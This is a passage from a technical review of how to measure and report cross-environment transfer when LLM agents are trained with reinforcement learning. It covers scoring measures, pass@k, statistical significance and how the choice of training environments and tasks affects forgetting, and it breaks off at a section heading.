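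A report should show the score before and after training for every held-out environment, and keep the held-in gain separate. It can add the mean and the largest loss. Publishing the raw scores also lets readers catch mistakes. For the 3-billion-parameter agent trained on SearchQA, Xi and colleagues print an overall gain of 4.56 points, but the five scores in the same row give 7.37.

### Absolute change, relative change and ranks

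The same scores can support opposite conclusions when one benchmark has a low baseline. Suppose two agents start from the same model, and each benchmark has 100 tasks.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Mean absolute change | Mean relative change | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2 | 50 | | | |
| Agent P | 4 | 45 | −1.5 points | +45% | 3 |
| Agent Q | 1 | 60 | +4.5 points | −15% | 3 |

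Agent Q is better by absolute change, agent P is better by relative change, and the two tie by rank. The relative figures depend mostly on benchmark A, where the agents differ by three tasks out of 100. Ranking gives that difference the same weight as the 15-task difference on benchmark B.

Absolute change is usually the safest of the three measures, but it can miss forgetting. Agent Q's score on benchmark A fell by half, from 2% to 1%, which is an absolute change of only one point. A model that starts at 2% can't lose more than two points, so a benchmark on which it scores near zero is almost useless for detecting harm. To detect both gains and losses, a developer needs benchmarks on which the starting model scores near the middle of the range.

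Ranks are also weak because they compare the trained agents only with one another. When Liu and colleagues used a sum of ranks to compare four training environments, ScienceWorld came first, even though training on it lowered all three held-out scores by between 2.1 and 2.5 points. The rank is useful for showing that ScienceWorld did the least damage, but a reader could not tell from the rank alone that it did any.

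Relative changes also make errors harder to notice. In Liu and colleagues' main results, the WebShop score of one agent trained on ALFWorld falls 20%, from 38.3 to 30.5. A later table gives a score of 17.8 and a fall of 54% for what should be the same agent, a discrepancy that only the raw scores reveal.

### The starting model sets the sign

Every change in score depends on which model is the reference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a success rate near zero on WebShop, so Liu and colleagues first trained it there with 20 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised the rate to 34.4%. They used this checkpoint as their starting model. After further training on ALFWorld, it scored 15.2% on WebShop, which is lower than the starting model's score but higher than the original model's.

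ALFWorld training lowered the agent's score by 19.2 points from the checkpoint, but the final agent still scored about 15 points higher than the original Llama model. Only the first comparison measures the effect of ALFWorld training, because the gain over the original model came from the earlier 20 steps on WebShop. The second would matter to someone deciding whether to replace the original model with the final agent.

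A claim about one training stage should use the checkpoint from immediately before that stage as its reference. Surge AI's office study instead used the model from before imitation training.

Transfer can look more impressive than it is even when it is measured against the right reference. If a starting model fails mainly because it writes invalid tool calls, almost any training that fixes its format will raise its scores on many benchmarks. That improvement is real, but it is weak evidence of better planning or judgement. Reporting how many invalid calls the starting model made would help readers judge how much of the gain could have come from fixing the format.

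### One attempt or several

The scores so far are averages over single attempts, known as pass@1. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task with probability $\rho$ on each attempt, pass@k equals $1 - (1-\rho)^k$.

The agent's true success rate is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k from $n$ attempts, of which $c$ succeed:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

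The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts in which every attempt fails. With two successes in eight attempts and $k = 4$, it is 15/70, so the estimate is 0.79. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.25 straight into the first formula gives only 0.68. This method is biased, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the estimator with binomial coefficients is unbiased, and that no unbiased estimator exists when there are fewer than $k$ attempts. The eight attempts per task in Xi and colleagues' study would be enough for pass@8 but not for pass@16.

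Two agents can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@8. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. An agent with an even chance of solving each task on every attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%. Training that turned the second agent into the first would leave pass@1 unchanged but halve the number of tasks the agent could ever solve, an effect researchers call narrowing.

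Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, reported narrowing in the puzzles Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake (where the agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice). During training, pass@1 rose slightly while pass@8 fell. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both measures rose. The final scores for the two grid puzzles, before and after standard reinforcement learning, are less uniform than these trends.

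| Starting model | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@8 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |

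The pattern appears in all four models on FrozenLake. In Sokoban, pass@8 fell clearly in only one model and rose in two. The Sudoku evidence is weak because three of the models solved nothing before training. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell to zero on both measures, which is a collapse rather than narrowing. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once. They also define pass@1 as the success rate of the most probable attempt, whereas other papers average over sampled attempts, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

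They attribute this to the puzzles' notation being unfamiliar to the models. They measured unfamiliarity with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. Perplexity was about 164 for the symbols on a Sokoban board, although each cell can take only seven values. An agent that can't interpret the board may settle on the few routes that happened to work. This explanation fits the contrast with ALFWorld and WebShop, which describe their states in ordinary language.

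These agents were tested in the environments they trained in, so the results show narrowing within those environments, not poor transfer to new ones. They also show that pass@1 can rise while the range of tasks an agent can solve shrinks. This matters for further training with GRPO because, with eight rollouts per task, a lower pass@8 leaves more tasks with no successful rollout to learn from.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of problems an agent can solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 new questions for which the second search depends on the result of the first. Pass@1 hardly changed, but with 64 attempts per question the trained agent solved 81 questions, against 77 for the starting model. It gained five questions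 and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that training expanded the range of questions the agent can solve.

It is also hard to show that an agent could not solve a question before training, because an agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail 64 times in a row about half the time. Zhai and colleagues have stronger evidence that reinforcement learning preserved a wider range of solvable questions than imitation learning did when both used the same training questions. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine test questions that the imitation agent missed, and the reverse happened once.

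### How much of a change is chance

A benchmark score would be different with other tasks, even if the agent were the same. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate this source of error from the luck of individual attempts. For $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts each, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

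where $\rho$ is the agent's chance of success on a task and $\tau^2$ is the variance of that chance across tasks. Increasing $N$ shrinks only the second term.

The starting model's score of 33.63 on TextCraft comes from 100 tasks with eight attempts each. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, the standard error would be 1.7 points. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and more attempts per task would not reduce it. The actual standard error lies between these two values. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the error from the choice of tasks can be ignored when a claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark, but a claim about transfer nearly always concerns more than those tasks.

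Developers can reduce this error without adding tasks by comparing the starting model and the trained agent task by task. A task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), such paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can. Paired comparisons require results for each task, which few papers publish.

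In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much chance affects an agent's score by running each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to fix issues in code repositories. For a given agent and setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation.

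The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at that level, a developer needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. Scores on smaller benchmarks vary more between runs. If their tasks were equally unpredictable, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points on 89 tasks and 7.5 points on 20.

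Training is random, so measuring how much a result depends on the seed requires further training runs, not just repeated tests of one trained agent. Suppose three runs change a held-out score by +6, +1 and −4 points. The mean is +1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +13. Three runs are weak evidence for a small effect, though they are much better than one, which gives no information about this variation. Liu and colleagues trained with three seeds.

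They also averaged the last four checkpoints of each run, from steps 105 to 150, which avoids the upward bias from choosing the best one. However, the same chance events affect all checkpoints from a run, so four checkpoints are not equivalent to four separate training runs. The choice of checkpoint can also affect whether narrowing appears. In Sokoban training that Chen and colleagues followed for 1,000 steps, pass@k rose over the first 400 steps and then declined.

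Public baselines add a different kind of error, as the starting model's two DeepSWE scores in Surge AI's coding study showed. The p-value for the trained model's gain on DeepSWE (the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect) is 0.055 against the public score and 0.008 against the firm's own score. Mehta and colleagues used the public baseline for their headline result, which made the gain smaller. Choosing whichever baseline gave the larger gain would have biased the result.

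### Significance on one benchmark and on several

The largest gain in the coding study was on SWE-Marathon, where the starting model solved one of 20 tasks and the trained model five. Fisher's exact test takes the total of six successes in 40 runs as fixed and asks how they might have been divided by chance. The probability that the starting model would get at most one of them is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{0}\binom{20}{6} + \binom{20}{1}\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{40}{6}} = \frac{38{,}760 + 310{,}080}{3{,}838{,}380} = 0.091.$$

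An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 0.18. A 20-point gain on 20 tasks could easily be luck.

Mehta and colleagues used Boschloo's test, which doesn't hold the total number of successes fixed and usually has more power than Fisher's exact test. It gives a p-value of 0.089. A paired test wouldn't make the result significant either, because even if the trained model solved the one task that the starting model solved and four others, the exact p-value would be 0.125.

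The table gives their results for each benchmark, using the public baselines for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained model | 95% interval for the gain (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439/731 | 474/731 | −0.2 to 9.7 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 35/113 | 49/113 | −0.2 to 24.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60/89 | 73/89 | 1.8 to 26.8 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1/74 | 8/66 | 2.5 to 20.8 | 0.010 |
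| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0/66 | 5/66 | 0.6 to 16.5 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1/20 | 5/20 | −3.2 to 42.3 | 0.089 |

Three of the six results are not significant at the usual 0.05 level, and running six tests raises the chance of at least one false positive above 5%. But all six gains are positive, and the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines this evidence without mixing easy and hard benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculates the trained model's expected number of successes if the two models were equally good, then adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers.

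Mehta and colleagues left out Terminal-Bench 3, which shares most of its tasks with Terminal-Bench 4. On the remaining five benchmarks, the trained model had 35.5 more successes than expected, with a standard deviation of 10.5. The p-value is 0.0007 for all five, 0.004 for the three released after the firm had collected its training data, and 0.02 without the two that rely on public baselines.

Pooling gives good evidence that the trained model is better on this collection of benchmarks, but not that it is better at every kind of task in the collection. SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format as part of the training data, accounts for 72% of the weight in the pooled estimate of 7.0 points, while SWE-Marathon accounts for 2%. If all five benchmarks counted equally, the mean gain would be 11.9 points. Regardless of the pooled p-value, the claim that training helped with multi-hour projects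 is still based on four extra tasks.

### The minimum table

A developer who claims transfer should report results in a table with a row for every environment or benchmark tested, including those where scores did not improve. Each row should give the number of tasks and attempts, the scores before and after training, and a margin of error. If each task was attempted several times, the table can also include pass@k before and after training.

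Some information applies to the whole table and belongs beside it:

- the exact starting checkpoint, and who measured its scores
- the number of training runs, and how much the results varied between them
- the rule for choosing the final checkpoint, and whether the developer fixed it in advance
- the harness and sampling settings for each test

The table below applies this format to Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent trained on BabyAI. Its margins are the widest that the tasks and attempts could produce, because calculating narrower ones would require results for each task. They assume that the agents always or never solve a given task, and that pairing the results cancels none of the variation. The loss on WebShop is well outside even this wide margin, while the held-out mean is not distinguishable from zero. The margins don't cover variation between training runs.

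| Test environment | Tasks × attempts | Starting model | Trained agent | Change | Widest 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (held-in) | 90 × 8 | 67.00 | 88.79 | +21.79 | ±11.7 |
| WebShop | 200 × 8 | 28.59 | 10.25 | −18.34 | ±7.5 |
| SearchQA | 400 × 8 | 31.19 | 29.41 | −1.78 | ±6.4 |
| TextCraft | 100 × 8 | 33.63 | 39.25 | +5.62 | ±13.3 |
| ALFWorld | 200 × 8 | 26.56 | 28.13 | +1.57 | ±8.7 |
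| Mean of the four held-out environments | | 29.99 | 26.76 | −3.23 | ±4.7 |

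## Choosing which environments to train on

Developers often have to train an agent without knowing where it will be used. Liu and colleagues asked which training environments do the least damage to an agent's other abilities. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban or ScienceWorld, and tested each agent in the environments it had not trained in. Each run lasted 150 steps of GRPO, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. The reward was 10 for a success, with 0.1 deducted for each invalid action.

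They repeated the experiment from two starting checkpoints. The WebShop checkpoint is the Llama model after the 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop described earlier. The fine-tuned checkpoint also had supervised fine-tuning on expert ScienceWorld rollouts, mixed with a smaller number of ALFWorld and WebShop rollouts that the WebShop checkpoint had generated. ScienceWorld results come only from the fine-tuned checkpoint, because the WebShop checkpoint almost never succeeded there.

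### State information richness and planning complexity

Liu and colleagues suggest that two properties of a training environment help preserve an agent's other abilities. The first, state information richness, is the amount the agent must read at each step, which they measure by the average number of characters in a state. The second, planning complexity, is the difficulty of making a plan with many steps, which they measure by average rollout length, counting every failed rollout as 50 steps. They take both measurements from 128 rollouts of the fine-tuned checkpoint in each environment.

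The table shows these measurements alongside each agent's sum of ranks on the held-out tests (lower is better) and its average held-out change in points, calculated from the published scores. All results except those in the last column are for the fine-tuned checkpoint.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Average rollout length | Held-in gain | Mean held-out change | Rank sum | Rank sum, both checkpoints |
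|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 | 3 | |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 | 5 | 7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 | 6 | 10 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 | 8 | 10 |

ScienceWorld and Sokoban, which did the least damage, have long states and long rollouts. WebShop has long states but shorter rollouts, and ALFWorld has long rollouts but short states. Liu and colleagues infer that a good training environment is demanding in both respects.

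Four environments provide only weak evidence of a correlation. The rank correlation between rollout length and the rank sums is 0.6, and 5 of the 24 possible orderings of four environments would match at least as well. For characters per state, the correlation is 0.4, and 9 of the 24 orderings would match at least as well. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. Liu and colleagues also looked for explanatory properties after seeing the results, which makes a chance match more likely. They describe the evidence as "indicative rather than conclusive", although their abstract says that the two properties "strongly correlate" with generalisation.

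The measurements are questionable because the character count seems to measure the length of the prompt more than the information in the state. The example Sokoban state in the paper's appendix is about 3,000 characters long, close to the reported average. The list of walls, boxes and targets takes up only about 400 of those characters and appears twice, once for the current step and once for the previous one. Most of the rest is the rules of the game, which never change.

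Rollout length, similarly, depends mostly on how often the starting model fails. If it succeeds with probability $p$ and its successful rollouts take $L$ steps on average, the measure is

$$pL + 50(1 - p).$$

The fine-tuned checkpoint solved 14.1% of Sokoban tasks in the main evaluation. If it did equally well in the 128 rollouts, $L$ is about 7 steps, compared with 8 in WebShop and 14 in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Training rollouts in Sokoban also stopped after 15 steps, so the agent never practised longer plans. Sokoban was hard for this model, but the figure of 44.0 doesn't show that its tasks required long plans.

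Another, simpler explanation for the ranking is that an agent that learns less in training changes less, and so may forget less. The held-in gain has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the rank sums, higher than that of either proposed property.

### Training Sokoban for longer

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training the Sokoban agents for 300 steps instead of 150. Their held-in gains rose to about 68 points, more than ALFWorld training had produced, but their combined rank sum worsened only from 7 to 8, still better than the 10 for both ALFWorld and WebShop. They also extended ScienceWorld training to 240 steps, which raised the held-in gain to 41.8 points and the rank sum from 3 to 5. They conclude that how much an agent learns does not by itself determine how much it forgets.

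The study's most surprising result is that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, worked better than training on ALFWorld, a simulated household. The Sokoban agent scored higher on ScienceWorld, although ScienceWorld has rooms and containers, as ALFWorld does.

The rank sums make this comparison harder to judge because each agent faces a different set of tests. The fairest comparison uses only the environments in which neither agent trained:

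| Test | Starting checkpoint | Before training | After ALFWorld | After Sokoban, 150 steps | After Sokoban, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | WebShop checkpoint | 34.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| WebShop | Fine-tuned checkpoint | 38.3 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 36.9 |
| ScienceWorld | Fine-tuned checkpoint | 18.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 9.7 |

Sokoban's advantage on ScienceWorld disappears with longer training, even though the paper's abstract uses ScienceWorld as its example of an abstract puzzle beating a realistic environment. Sokoban keeps a clear advantage only on WebShop, and only when training starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint. Every score in the table is also below the starting score, so training on Sokoban at best preserved existing abilities.

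Still, household training was never clearly better than training on the puzzle in these comparisons, so a developer should not assume that a realistic environment will do less harm to the agent's other skills.

### Adding irrelevant text to observations

A correlation can't show that richer states cause better generalisation, so Liu and colleagues also changed the states directly. They call the method state information augmentation. It works as follows:

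1. The environment produces its usual observation.
2. A program picks some text that has no bearing on the goal. In ALFWorld this might be a sentence about a rusty thermos near the sink, in WebShop an advertisement, and in Sokoban a pile of rubble outside the walls.
3. The program inserts the text into what the agent reads. The task, the available actions and the reward stay the same.
4. GRPO trains the agent as before.

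The developer increases the amount of text until held-in performance starts to drop. Liu and colleagues recommend adding the text to only half of the rollouts, but their listed settings are 50% for the fine-tuned checkpoint and 100% for the WebShop checkpoint.

They report the effect as a relative change in the total held-out score,

$$\frac{\sum (\text{score with added text} - \text{score without})}{\sum \text{score without}}.$$

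For the WebShop checkpoint trained on ALFWorld, the held-out score with added text rises from 15.2 to 23.8 on WebShop and falls from 14.0 to 11.2 on Sokoban. The formula gives a combined gain of $(35.0 - 29.2)/29.2 = 19.9\%$, but the published table lists 32.6%. The other two results for this checkpoint are also about 13 percentage points too high, while those for the fine-tuned checkpoint are correct. The abstract that ICLR published in 2026 contains no corrected figures.

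| Starting checkpoint | Trained in | Mean held-out score before training | Without added text | With added text | Recalculated change | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 | +19.9% | +32.6% |
| WebShop | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 | +22.0% | +35.5% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 | +29.6% | +42.5% |
| Fine-tuned | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 | +7.0% | +7.0% |
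| Fine-tuned | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 | +33.4% | +33.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 | +5.7% | +5.7% |

The effect is still positive in all six cases after this correction, and the held-in gains changed by at most four points. That is encouraging for a change that takes so little effort. But 14 of the 15 individual held-out scores are still below those of the starting checkpoint, so the added text reduced forgetting without producing much positive transfer. Four scores, all on WebShop or ALFWorld, account for about 80% of the total improvement.

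Liu and colleagues say that this experiment confirms the causal role of state richness, but the results don't fit that explanation well. ALFWorld has by far the shortest states, so it should have gained most from extra text, yet the largest gains came from Sokoban for one checkpoint and WebShop for the other.

At the settings used for WebShop, the program added only one product detail and one advertisement to each product page, where the states already averaged about 3,000 characters. Starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint, making this addition in half of the rollouts raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0 to 25.8. A slightly longer page seems unlikely to have done this by making the state richer. The random variation may have made it harder for the agent to rely on a fixed page layout, or the result may be partly luck. Adding the same irrelevant sentence every time would help separate the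 effect of length from that of variation.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tried a harsher version of the idea. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters in synthetic customer-service environments, where another language model sometimes altered the user's behaviour or the results of tool calls. Users could be vague or change their minds, and tools could fail or return truncated or misleading output. Some of the noise was irrelevant detail, as in the Liu study, but much of it gave the agent new problems to solve.

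Each task had 64 rollouts, at most half of them noisy. Training began without noise and added more noise whenever the agent did nearly as well with it as without it. The method calculated GRPO-style advantages separately for clean and noisy rollouts, because otherwise a rollout could get a positive advantage just for having an easier environment.

On six ordinary test domains from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the noise-trained agents scored higher than agents trained without noise, by an average of 1.3 points for the 8B model and 1.8 points for the 32B model. On noisy versions of the same domains, the advantages were 3.8 and 4.7 points. These results independently support varying what the agent observes, though most of the benefit appears when the test has similar noise.

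Too much noise removed most of the benefit of training. On VitaBench's food-delivery tasks without noise, the untrained 8B model scored 13.75. Training without noise raised the score to 21.25 and the full method raised it to 22.25, but training with noise in every rollout raised it only to 14.75. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training. The WebShop checkpoint in the Liu study handled altered text in every rollout, probably because the harmless sentences never made a task harder to solve, as a misleading tool result can.

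### How realistic the environment needs to be

Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) tested realism more directly in *PhantomEnvironments*. They generated a fictional world of people linked by family and friendship, and used templates to write a short article about each person. The agent searches these articles to answer questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?" A question can require following up to seven such links, or hops. Simple rules generate both the questions and the answers, so the grader always has the right answer without needing a language model or human annotator.

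For comparison, they used the same method to train the same models on the same number of real questions, about 55,000, with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They trained each of four small models twice in each setting and tested them on six benchmarks of real-world search questions. Scores are F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer.

Training on the fictional world worked surprisingly well, raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 24.5 to 44.7 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, whose questions may need up to 15 hops. Training on real questions worked better on the three benchmarks that use the 2018 Wikipedia, where the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.7 with real questions and 52.2 with fictional ones. On the three newer benchmarks, the advantage of real questions shrank for all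 four models and disappeared for the two Qwen models.

In one test, training on real questions seems to have taught an agent to rely more on facts it already knew. The test used SynthWorlds, a pair of benchmarks with the same questions, one using real names and the other invented ones, so the gap between the two scores shows how much the agent benefits from prior knowledge. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap was 8 points before training. It grew to 11 after training on real questions and vanished after training in the fictional world, where there were no familiar facts to remember.

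This is good evidence that the content of a training environment can be invented. It doesn't show that the task can be arbitrary, because the agents were trained and tested on the same task, using a search tool to answer multi-hop questions. The evidence supports replacing real customer records with fictional ones, for example, but not replacing customer service with a puzzle.

The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) compares more than 300 environments and argues that transfer between two environments depends on whether they require the same abilities, such as deduction or planning, rather than on whether they share a label like "healthcare" or "web". This fits the fictional-world result, but mapping the abilities that environments require does not measure transfer between them.

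Kabra and colleagues also varied the complexity of their questions, which bears on the two properties that Liu and colleagues proposed. One version of the environment had only chains of hops. Another added comparisons, such as which of two people is older, and another added constraints, such as a friend whose hobby is reading. The version with only chains transferred at least as well overall as either of the others. Adding comparisons helped mainly on real questions that also asked for comparisons.

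Constraints made transfer worse, even though they made the questions longer and apparently harder. The agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because one unusual detail, such as a rare hobby, was often enough to find the right article in one query. They no longer had to break the question into steps, as real questions require. Extra detail can make a task easier to exploit. Kabra and colleagues conclude that hops drive transfer, which gives some support to planning complexity. However, all three versions contained chains of hops, so the experiment doesn't show that long chains train better agents than short ones.

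Richness could also mean the variety of states an agent can reach. *State2State* (2026) trains agents to reach states that they have found by exploring, and suggests, as an idea for future work, that environments with more varied reachable states may help. ALFWorld could have many such states even though its descriptions are short. This variety may be closer to what developers want from a rich environment than the length of its text.

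Task structure may also explain the poor transfer from BabyAI. Xi and colleagues blamed the list of available actions that BabyAI shows at every step. Liu and Sjoqvist tested this explanation in a 2026 student project at Stanford, *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?*, by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without the list. BabyAI scores rose by about five points in both cases, and ALFWorld scores did not change. Hiding the list during testing lowered scores by 4.8 points for the agent trained with it and 4.2 points for the agent trained without it. Liu and Sjoqvist argue that transfer is poor because BabyAI teaches agents to act on the nearest plausible object, which fails on household tasks with several stages.

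The experiment is too weak to settle the question. The untrained model solved only one of the 80 ALFWorld games, so the test could hardly detect harm. The experiment also used one training run per condition and did not include WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model had lost 18 points. However, the result is evidence against a simple dependence on the list within BabyAI.

### Why one study finds losses and the other gains

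Liu and colleagues mostly found losses on held-out environments, whereas Xi and colleagues found small average gains. Part of the difference comes from the choice of environments. Xi and colleagues included BabyAI and TextCraft, where scores rose after most kinds of training, and Liu and colleagues did not. But the two studies also disagree on the pair of environments they share:

| Study | Starting model | Train on ALFWorld, test on WebShop | Train on WebShop, test on ALFWorld |
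|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | WebShop checkpoint | −19.2 | −15.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Fine-tuned checkpoint | −7.8 | −4.9 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +6.6 | +9.9 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +5.7 | −2.4 |

The starting checkpoint is the most obvious reason. The WebShop checkpoint had just learned to shop, so later training could erase that skill. The Qwen models had not trained on WebShop during the experiment, so they had less shopping skill to lose.

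This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a skill learned by reinforcement learning can survive later training. Xi and colleagues also trained a Qwen agent on WebShop until it scored 86.5, and it still scored 86.0 there after training on ALFWorld. Perhaps 20 steps of practice left the Llama agent with a fragile skill, while training to convergence gave the Qwen agent a more durable one. Even so, the WebShop checkpoint also lost 15 points on ALFWorld, where it had received no earlier reinforcement learning.

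The model family and the test setup could both matter. Liu and colleagues list the available actions at every step in all four environments, while Xi and colleagues do so only in BabyAI. Without a list, an untrained model may fail because it writes invalid actions, and training in almost any environment could teach it to follow the format more carefully. Providing the list removes some of this easy improvement. WebShop scoring also differs, since Xi and colleagues give partial credit and Liu and colleagues count only successes.

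Nobody has separated these explanations. The most useful experiment would be to train one model on ALFWorld, with and without a short period of WebShop practice first, and test it under both setups. Until someone does this, a developer whose starting model has already had agent training should expect results closer to those of Liu and colleagues, and should test the abilities that the earlier training produced.

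### Easy and hard tasks in one environment

Developers must also decide which tasks to use within an environment. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each of their five environments into easy and hard groups, according to how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on them before training. They then trained separate agents on each group. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on unseen hard tasks:

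| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the hard-task gain that easy training achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |

On WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the hard-task score by 60.1 points, nearly as much as training on hard tasks did. Easy and hard tasks there probably require mostly the same skills, such as searching, reading a product page and choosing options. Training on easy tasks helped less in SearchQA and TextCraft, where hard tasks may require abilities that easy ones don't, such as refining a failed query or following a longer chain of recipes.

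When scored on all tasks, the larger model did better after hard training than after easy training in four of the five environments, with an average advantage of 3.4 points across all five. The 3-billion-parameter model did better after hard training in only two, and the average advantage was 1.0 point. One likely reason is that the smaller model scored 2.3 on hard TextCraft tasks before training, so most groups of eight rollouts would have contained no success for GRPO to learn from. Across all TextCraft tasks, it scored 4.6 points lower after hard training than after easy training.

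Training on easy tasks before hard ones can reduce this problem. In Xi and colleagues' table, this order beat every alternative in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment, although they say it was best in most cases. It beat the reverse order in nine of the ten, by an average of 1.9 points. Its average advantage over mixing all the tasks was only 0.6 points, which is too small to rely on without repeated training runs.

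These tests all took place in the training environment. They show that a developer can get good performance on the hardest tasks without collecting only those tasks, but they don't show whether training on easy or hard tasks transfers better to a different environment. To find out, a developer could test agents trained on easy tasks and agents trained on hard tasks in the same held-out environments.

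## Deciding how many environments and how much variety

After choosing what kind of environments to use, a developer still has to decide how to divide effort between writing more tasks for existing environments and building new ones with new tools and data. Adding a task to an existing shop environment takes fairly little work because the tools are already there, while a new environment needs its own code, database and tests.

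The largest study of this choice is Apple's *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026). Szot, Abnar and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks, trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections of them, and measured how well each model worked with tools it had not seen.

### A generator with separate controls

The SynthAPI generator uses a language model to write simulated apps in eight categories, such as shopping, finance and messaging. For each app, the model lists what a user can do, designs a database, and writes Python functions that read or change the data. These functions are the agent's tools. The 64 apps have 10,472 tools in total, with a median of 144 per app.

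The model then writes tasks for each app. Each task has an instruction, a starting database, a grader that checks the final database, and a program that solves the task. SynthAPI keeps a task only if the grader rejects the starting database and accepts the one the program produces.

The researchers can set four quantities separately:

- $A$ is the number of apps, and each new app brings new tools and a new database design.
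- $T$ is the number of instructions per app.
- $S$ is the number of starting databases per instruction, so that an agent might have to buy a red mug from several differently stocked shops.
- $D$ is the number of batches of data in each database, where one batch makes the task possible and the others add distractors, such as similar products.

The total number of training tasks is $N = A \times T \times S$. Raising $D$ makes the tasks harder without adding to their number.

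The best division depended on the total number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly best with 4,096 or more. Similarly, one starting database per instruction worked best up to 512 tasks, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that.

Adding new apps helped more than adding tasks to the small sets of apps, although more tasks could still have exercised unused tools. Even with 1,024 tasks per app, the tasks in the median app used only 51% of its tools.

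### The scaling law

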